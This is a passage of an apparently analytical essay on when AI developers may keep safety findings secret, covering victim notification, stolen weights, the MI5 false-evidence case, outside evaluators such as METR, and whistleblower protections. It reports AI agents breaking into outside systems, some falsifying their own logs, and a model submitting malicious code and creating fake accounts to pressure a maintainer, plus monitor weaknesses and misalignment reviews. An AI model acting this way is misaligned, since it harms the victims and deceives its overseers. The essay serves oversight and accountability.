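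According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta says the public can't know the true extent of the problem because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found. It described its response as transparent and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

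OpenAI has a point about being singled out. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that while reporting remains voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. A rival's lawyer could read the complaint and advise their client to disclose less in future. But the answer is to make every developer report the same things. Treating a company leniently because it disclosed some incidents would reward it for choosing which ones to disclose.

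The federal inquiry could reveal more about what the companies withheld. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the Commission wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards, among other things, and Axios later reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The Commission can act against deceptive practices, including misleading omissions, so it can compare what the companies knew with what they told customers.

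After a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, Bonta's office itself told Fortune (2026) that it could not comment on potential or ongoing investigations, "even to confirm or deny" them. Many prosecutors follow this policy, partly because a suspect who learns of an investigation may destroy evidence. But Bonta's office makes exceptions too, since he publicly announced the investigation of OpenAI in September.

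### What victims need to know

The owners of a system that a model has broken into can change their passwords, restore damaged files and warn their customers only if they know about the break-in. Hugging Face found the intruders by itself, but a smaller organisation might not have noticed for months. While the developer stays silent, the victim keeps relying on a system that the developer knows is unsafe.

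The developer also has evidence that the victim can't get anywhere else. An AI agent in a company's test usually leaves logs, which may show when it got in, which accounts it used, what it copied and whether it left anything behind. This evidence can save the victim weeks of work. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their logs, so a developer should also say how reliable its records are. The effort this takes is a poor excuse for not helping, since the developer's own test caused the damage.

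Every US state has a law requiring companies to notify people when thieves take certain kinds of personal information. These laws generally put the duty on the company that held the information. Hugging Face might have to notify its users after a break-in, but these laws don't require the company whose AI agents broke in to notify Hugging Face. An AI reporting law could easily fix this by requiring developers to notify every identifiable victim within a set number of hours.

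A developer that isn't yet sure its model was responsible can still warn that "one of our systems may have entered yours." If the warning proves wrong, the recipient will have done some unnecessary checking, whereas a week's silence could let someone else use the same way in. The risk of a lawsuit doesn't justify making the victim bear losses that a phone call could prevent. Lawyers may warn that notifying a victim amounts to an admission and could lead to a suit, and they are probably right about the risk, but that is a reason to buy insurance.

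The victim of a breach needs only some of what the developer knows. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's systems, the hospital needs to know which accounts the agent used and how to repair the flaw that let it in, but not the agent's instructions, its scores on hacking tests or the name of the unreleased model. If the flaw is in another company's software, the developer should tell that company about it too. The developer should not make the hospital sign a confidentiality agreement before explaining what happened, because the hospital may have to warn its patients.

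In an earlier case, caused by people rather than a faulty test, Anthropic sensibly told those affected before it told the public. In mid-September 2025 it detected a spying campaign that used its programming tool, Claude Code, and that it later attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. Over about ten days it investigated, banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after detecting the campaign. That is a long delay, but it had already notified the known targets.

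This order works only if the developer can identify and contact the victims. When agents have acted across many websites, the developer may not know every site they accessed, or may have no working address for the owners. It then has to announce the incident publicly and explain what traces to look for. If it refused to confirm or deny the incident, the victims it couldn't contact would remain uninformed.

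### Silence while intruders are inside

A company that has just discovered intruders in its network has a good reason to say nothing publicly. If the intruders learn they have been noticed, they may destroy evidence, copy what they can or hide a second way in. Investigators often want to watch them for a while so that they can close every entrance at once. A reporter who asks during this time should get the same answer the company always gives about possible intrusions.

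Google detected the attack that led to the *EPIC* ruling in mid-December 2009 and announced it about four weeks later, on 12 January 2010. AT&T waited about twelve weeks. It learned in April 2024 that hackers claimed to have copied its records, which turned out to cover the calls and texts of nearly all its mobile customers. It told the public on 12 July, after the Justice Department had twice approved a delay under the securities rule. AT&T's customers couldn't take precautions during that time, but an official outside the company had to approve the delay, and the approvals expired.

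A developer can adopt both conditions even if its shares aren't listed. It could ask the authorities to agree to a delay, set a date for announcing the breach, and announce it earlier if the intruders have left or learned they were detected. Victims should not have to wait for that date. If the intruders may be reading email, the developer can avoid alerting them by phoning victims instead.

This reason for silence rarely applies when the intruders are the developer's own agents. The company can switch them off, so it needn't worry about an intruder escaping. It may need a few days to work out what happened and get a software flaw fixed. After that, it can announce the incident and withhold only the details of any flaw that is still unfixed.

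### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model on his own computers without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. Suppose a company finds signs that someone has copied an unreleased model that can design pathogens. A reporter asks whether the model has been stolen.

If the company confirms the theft, the thief learns that it has noticed, and he may move the files before investigators find him. Confirmation would also prove that the files are genuine, which would raise their price because criminals who buy stolen data often worry about fakes. A more precise answer, such as "They took one of the two models," would show a thief who took both that the company has noticed only part of the theft.

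If a company is investigating a theft and someone asks whether one has occurred, answering "no" would be a lie. Refusing to answer protects the investigation only if the company has always refused such questions, because a new refusal would suggest that something had been stolen. Most companies would find this policy painful, because customers like to hear that their supplier is secure.

Legal duties to disclose stolen model weights vary widely by company. California doesn't require a report unless the theft leads to death or injury, which is too late to prevent that harm. The European code gives a signatory five days to tell the AI Office confidentially. Anthropic, as a listed company, would almost certainly have to treat the theft of its best model as material and disclose it in a public filing within four business days of reaching that conclusion, unless the Attorney General agreed to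 a delay. A stolen copy of OpenAI's model would be just as dangerous, but OpenAI has no listed shares and so would not yet have to make such a filing.

Theft of a model's weights also weakens the argument for secrecy about what the model can do, because the developer can no longer block dangerous uses of the stolen copy. The people who could limit the damage need to know quickly, so the developer should immediately tell the government about the theft and what tests showed about the model's most dangerous abilities. It should also warn other developers, because the thief may be inside their networks too.

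Earlier thefts of hacking tools offer two precedents. After the NSA lost control of the exploit that criminals later used in the WannaCry attack, it reportedly warned Microsoft privately about the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before the exploit appeared online. This protected everyone who installed the fix, but many organisations didn't know how urgent it was, and the attack hit them in May. In December 2020, the security company FireEye instead announced publicly that hackers had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences, and it published more than 300 countermeasures. Within a week, its investigation had exposed a much larger spying campaign, in which hackers had used software updates from the company SolarWinds to get into government agencies and businesses.

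A developer whose hacking model was stolen could do something similar by telling software companies which kinds of flaw the model finds most easily. The theft of a biology model is harder to respond to, because nobody can publish countermeasures to an unknown pathogen. Before saying anything to the reporter, the developer could confidentially ask laboratories that sell DNA to tighten their screening and health agencies to watch more closely for unusual outbreaks.

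## Who can check that a developer's silence is justified?

A developer that refuses to say whether its model can design a pathogen may be protecting the public or its own reputation. Reporters can't tell which from the refusal alone, so somebody else has to check. That person or organization needs access to the withheld findings and must be free to say something useful about them.

### Deciding openly to keep a secret

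The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a democracy can keep secrets if it openly decides to keep them. For instance, voters can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars without learning which cars are unmarked. A developer's published policy on when it will refuse to confirm or deny findings could meet a similar condition. But voters who dislike unmarked cars can replace the politicians who allowed them, while people who dislike a company's policy can do little except complain. This makes it more important that someone can check how the company applies its policy.

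In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen called a secret shallow if outsiders know that someone is withholding something, and deep if they have no idea there is anything to ask about. Most secrets fall in between, depending on how many people know, who they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. A redacted paragraph is a shallow secret, while the takeover of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents was a deep one until outside researchers noticed it.

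When a company will neither confirm nor deny a finding, a reporter who asks about it knows the question but not whether the company is keeping a secret. On Pozen's measures, the company can make any such secret shallower by telling its board, a regulator and an outside evaluator, even if it tells the reporter nothing more.

The philosopher Sissela Bok argued in *Secrets* (1982) that secrecy also shuts out criticism, so people who share a secret can hold on to mistaken beliefs that an outsider would have challenged. Even an honest safety team that has spent months worrying about what attackers might learn from an answer will find it hard to notice that attackers already know it.

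### Why a refusal is harder to check than a redaction

Anyone can point at a black bar and ask what is under it. An evaluator can compare the published text with the original, and if the original comes out years later, everyone can see whether the company had a good reason to hide it. A refusal leaves no gap to point at. An inspector has to ask the company whether it has a finding, and if the company says no, she has to decide whether to believe it. (If the company had published a hash of its answer, she could at least confirm that the answer hadn't changed.)

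A reviewer can reveal a dangerous finding by explaining why the developer's silence was justified. If she writes that the finding was too dangerous to mention, she has confirmed it. She needs to use the same wording she would use if the tests had found nothing, such as "We have seen the results for every model, and the company followed its policy."

Reporting on many refusals at once would be easier. Suppose a company refused to answer questions about 12 models in a year, and the inspector reports that one refusal protected only the company's image. Readers learn that the company abused its policy, but not which model the refusal concerned.

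### What MI5 told the courts

A recent British case shows how badly this kind of checking can fail. In late 2021 the BBC planned a programme about a man the courts call X. The journalist Daniel De Simone had gathered allegations that X was a dangerous extremist who had abused two partners, and that, to terrorise one of them, known as Beth, he had told her he worked for MI5, Britain's domestic security service. X was in fact an MI5 informant.

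The government asked the High Court to stop the BBC from naming X. In January 2022 a deputy director of MI5 told the court in a witness statement that the agency had neither confirmed nor denied to De Simone that X was an informant. This was false (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025, *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC*). In June 2020 MI5's head of communications had told De Simone that X was an informant, to persuade him to leave X out of a broadcast. They spoke nine times, once for 45 minutes, and the head of communications also departed from the "neither confirm nor deny" policy when discussing five other people De Simone was investigating.

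The false evidence affected how much of the case the judges heard in secret. It also affected Beth, who was suing MI5 over her treatment. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Beth v Security Service* (2025), the tribunal let MI5 keep refusing, in June 2024, to tell her whether X was its informant.

Two sets of independent checkers had suspected the truth: the special advocates, lawyers who represented the BBC's interests in the secret hearings, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees MI5. In August 2022 IPCO's inspectors found a written record that appeared to authorise the disclosure to De Simone. Their draft report concluded that MI5 had departed from its policy, but MI5 insisted that it hadn't.

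According to IPCO (2025), the commissioner then asked for documents from the time of the calls. MI5 had none and instead sent copies of its High Court evidence, in effect using the false statement to support itself. IPCO removed its correct finding from the final report in March 2024, partly because De Simone had not said in his own court statement that MI5 told him, but it kept its criticism of MI5's record-keeping.

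The truth came out only because De Simone later found notes and recordings of the calls. Even then, MI5 refused to confirm that X was an informant until May 2025, although its lawyers did not really dispute that the recordings were genuine. Carr and colleagues called this position "patently unrealistic" and said it cast formal doubt on a journalist who was telling the truth. They quoted an earlier judge's remark that neither confirming nor denying "is not a legal principle". A government body that wants to neither confirm nor deny something in court has to justify doing so, and must tell the judge about any exceptions it has made, in a closed hearing if necessary.

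MI5's own investigators had concluded that nobody lied on purpose, but they had not asked De Simone what the head of communications had told him. The judges wanted an independent investigation. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), it found that the man who spoke to De Simone had known throughout what he had done, that others at MI5 knew too, and that nobody had obtained proper authorisation. Beth's lawyers, in the Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ responds to inspectorate's findings that MI5 'lied' to courts*, say it also found that at least one senior officer had lied knowingly and repeatedly over several years.

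The consequences for MI5 have been mild. The government promised closer oversight, and MI5 apologised and paid compensation to settle Beth's claim, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026). On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5 or its officers would not be in the public interest, though Reuters' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026) notes that the court left the police free to pass evidence to prosecutors. One of the court's reasons was that a fine would take money from fighting terrorism. In *Spies and judges*, the legal commentator Green replies that polluting water companies are fined even though they could spend the money on reducing pollution.

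IPCO had legal powers, access to secret files and the relevant document, but it still backed down when faced with a confident denial. Evaluators of AI companies have weaker powers and should expect confident denials too. When a company says it has no finding, they should ask for the test logs and speak to people outside the company who may know better. The president of the tribunal that MI5 misled has called for "unannounced inspections" to test whether public bodies are telling the truth, according to the Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment on MI5's false evidence* (2025).

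A developer also needs to keep a record of every exception it makes to its silence. Without one, the press office may go on claiming in good faith that the company never discusses what its models can do, even after the chief executive has privately told an investor.

### What METR may say

METR has done more of this checking than any other outside group whose work is public. When METR wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed it the redacted text. For its later review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version with five passages Anthropic had not made public.

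METR still criticised Anthropic's reasoning after reading the full text. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misbehaviour was very low, but thought that several of the supporting claims were weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February argument about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

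*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) is the best evidence that someone outside the company needs to read the redacted parts. The reviewers tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

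Anthropic had the right to veto the review, so it could have prevented anyone from learning this. It didn't use that right or its right to redact, and METR changed no conclusions after Anthropic read the draft. But readers see only the reviews that companies allow, so they can't tell from a series of frank reviews how often a company would block a damaging one. The terms have varied considerably between METR projects.

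| METR's publication | What a company could stop |
|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March 2026 | Publication of its own non-public information, and any mention that it had taken part, if it left early enough |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Any part of the review, or all of it |
| Automated research review, November 2026 | Publication of non-public information, but METR could say that the company had used this right and whether its findings depended on the missing text |

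The November terms are the best of these for the public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

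METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". That wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the company was to the threshold.

### Redaction statements and silent exits

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

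Thompson's theory requires a statement like this, because it tells the public that information was withheld and how much the withholding matters. The statement also depends heavily on METR's judgement. The companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mention each removal because it considered none of them important enough. METR may be right about each detail taken alone, but many small removals that all spare a company embarrassment can still leave readers with too good an impression of it.

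A company could also leave the project without its participation being made public, as long as it left before approving the use of its information. Readers can't tell whether a missing company declined, dropped out or was never invited. The companies with the worst results have the most reason to leave, so a report produced on these terms may make the industry look safer than it is. METR offered this option to get companies to join a first attempt, which is understandable. Next time it could publish the list of participants before the work begins, so that any company that left would have to explain why.

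METR is unusually candid about these limits. It says that it needs good relations with the companies, that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor very relevant. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it for money. This is sensible, but an evaluator with no financial tie still depends on the company for access, and the company can give the next project to a more lenient evaluator.

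Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a more basic objection to relying on evaluators. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so an evaluator who reads the secret evidence is giving an opinion, unlike an accountant who verifies a company's profits by an agreed method. Other researchers can't improve on that opinion, or learn to form better ones, without seeing the evidence behind it. This is a strong reason to publish evidence about misalignment, but a weaker reason to publish a pathogen design, because publishing it would itself create the danger.

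Evaluators can also help before they publish anything, because a company that has to hand over its records has a good reason to look through them first. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real systems, and had found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that while gathering material to share with METR, the company discovered more transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

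### How much to see, and how much to publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators in its offices, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators similar access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes how this should work. Evaluators would see what employees doing similar work can see, and a company that denied a request would have to tell them why. Inspectors already work on site at nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses.

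Two early trials were useful but small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but they could not question the model involved or directly examine the infrastructure data.

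The paper sets out four options for what the public learns after a review. The evaluators might publish nothing, so the public wouldn't know that anyone had checked. They might announce only that a review took place, which could do more harm than saying nothing, because a company could advertise the review without revealing that it went badly. They might publish a summary, which would give the verdict but little evidence for it. The fourth option, which the paper recommends, is a detailed report at least every three months, covering the evidence, the review's limits and any recommendations that the company has not yet followed. The company could remove sensitive information for narrowly defined reasons, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the removed text mattered to their conclusions.

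A detailed report still can't mention a finding if revealing that it exists would be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious concerns that a company has not resolved to its board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency if that fails. When the finding is secret, this may be the evaluators' only effective protest, since they can't complain in public without revealing it. They should settle in advance which agency they would contact, because the company may later claim that confidentiality forbids it.

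External access to models matters as much as publication. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues described three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | They can question the model and read its answers, with minimal background information | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
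| AL2 | They can also see some of the model's internal workings, with substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | They can examine and retrain the whole model, with comprehensive information | A major leap, or a release decision that depends on the tests |

Evaluators with deeper access to a model are less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but they can also do more damage if they leak something or misuse the model. The paper argues that companies can manage this risk with ordinary precautions such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. The time evaluators get also matters. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

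These levels concern what a model can do, but someone checking a company's silence mostly needs to know what the company has found. An evaluator with full access to a model might test it for a month and never try the one question that alarmed the company's own biologists. Someone who had never used the model could learn what the company found in an afternoon by reading its internal test results. For this purpose, the information that comes with each level is more useful than the access to the model, and a right to interview the biologists would be more useful still.

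### Governments and competitors

Unlike METR, government testers with clearances can compare a company's finding with classified intelligence and read nuclear results that the law forbids the company to show anyone else. But the public may never hear what officials concluded, as with the nuclear tests of Anthropic's models. An agency can also have its own reasons for silence, as the NSA does when it learns of a weakness that would help it spy.

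The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a government tester can speak publicly. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, during one of the institute's tests in July, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had run the test with internet access on, so it was disclosing its own mishap as well as Anthropic's.

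Some outside checking is now compulsory. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the state's AI safety law, and that the European code of practice requires its signatories to use independent evaluators. Such an audit can establish that a company followed its published policy, but if the policy lets the company refuse to comment whenever it thinks best, the auditor will have little to object to.

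Competitors have the expertise to judge a finding, and sometimes they have made the same one. Under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, a company may hear about a rival's finding, test its own models and say whether the danger looks real. It can also say whether the finding would be news to others, which is hard for one company to judge alone.

But competitors are poor judges of whether silence is justified. They may all benefit if the public never learns about a fault that their models share, and a company might want a rival to stay silent about a capability that the company hopes to advertise first. The forum could reduce this problem by letting an evaluator with no stake in the companies attend its discussions and report how often members chose to keep a shared finding from the public.

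### Staff who speak out

The checks described so far work only if someone inside the company is willing to answer an evaluator's questions truthfully. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

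The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a reasonable rule about confidential documents while telling an evaluator something it ought to know. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the rules, the messages and the findings of OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI could show these to an independent reviewer, with the researchers' consent, and let the reviewer publish a conclusion. MI5's internal investigation shows the risk of relying on the employer's version alone. Whatever the truth, other employees may now hesitate before answering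 METR's questions, and an evaluator can't easily tell when someone withholds an answer.

In May 2024 Vox reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that even acknowledging the agreement would breach it. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. This was a deep secret in Pozen's sense, because people who did not know the agreement existed could not allow for it when interpreting a former employee's silence. After the story appeared, OpenAI said it would not enforce these terms and removed them from its exit papers.

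California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company about a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They need only have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company is doing in response.

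These rules suit an employee who thinks that a secret finding is putting people in danger, because she can tell the attorney general without making it public. But they don't cover many people who might notice such a finding, including contractors and employees who don't work on safety. Other laws protect some of these people. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, and federal law protects staff of listed companies who report shareholder fraud. But keeping quiet about a dangerous model may be neither illegal nor fraudulent.

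SB 53's list of protected recipients also leaves out journalists and independent evaluators. An employee who tells METR that her company has hidden a finding may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general, although METR is more likely to understand the finding. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list. Until they do, a company that gives METR employee-like access could promise in writing that its staff may answer METR's questions without asking permission, and let METR publish the promise.
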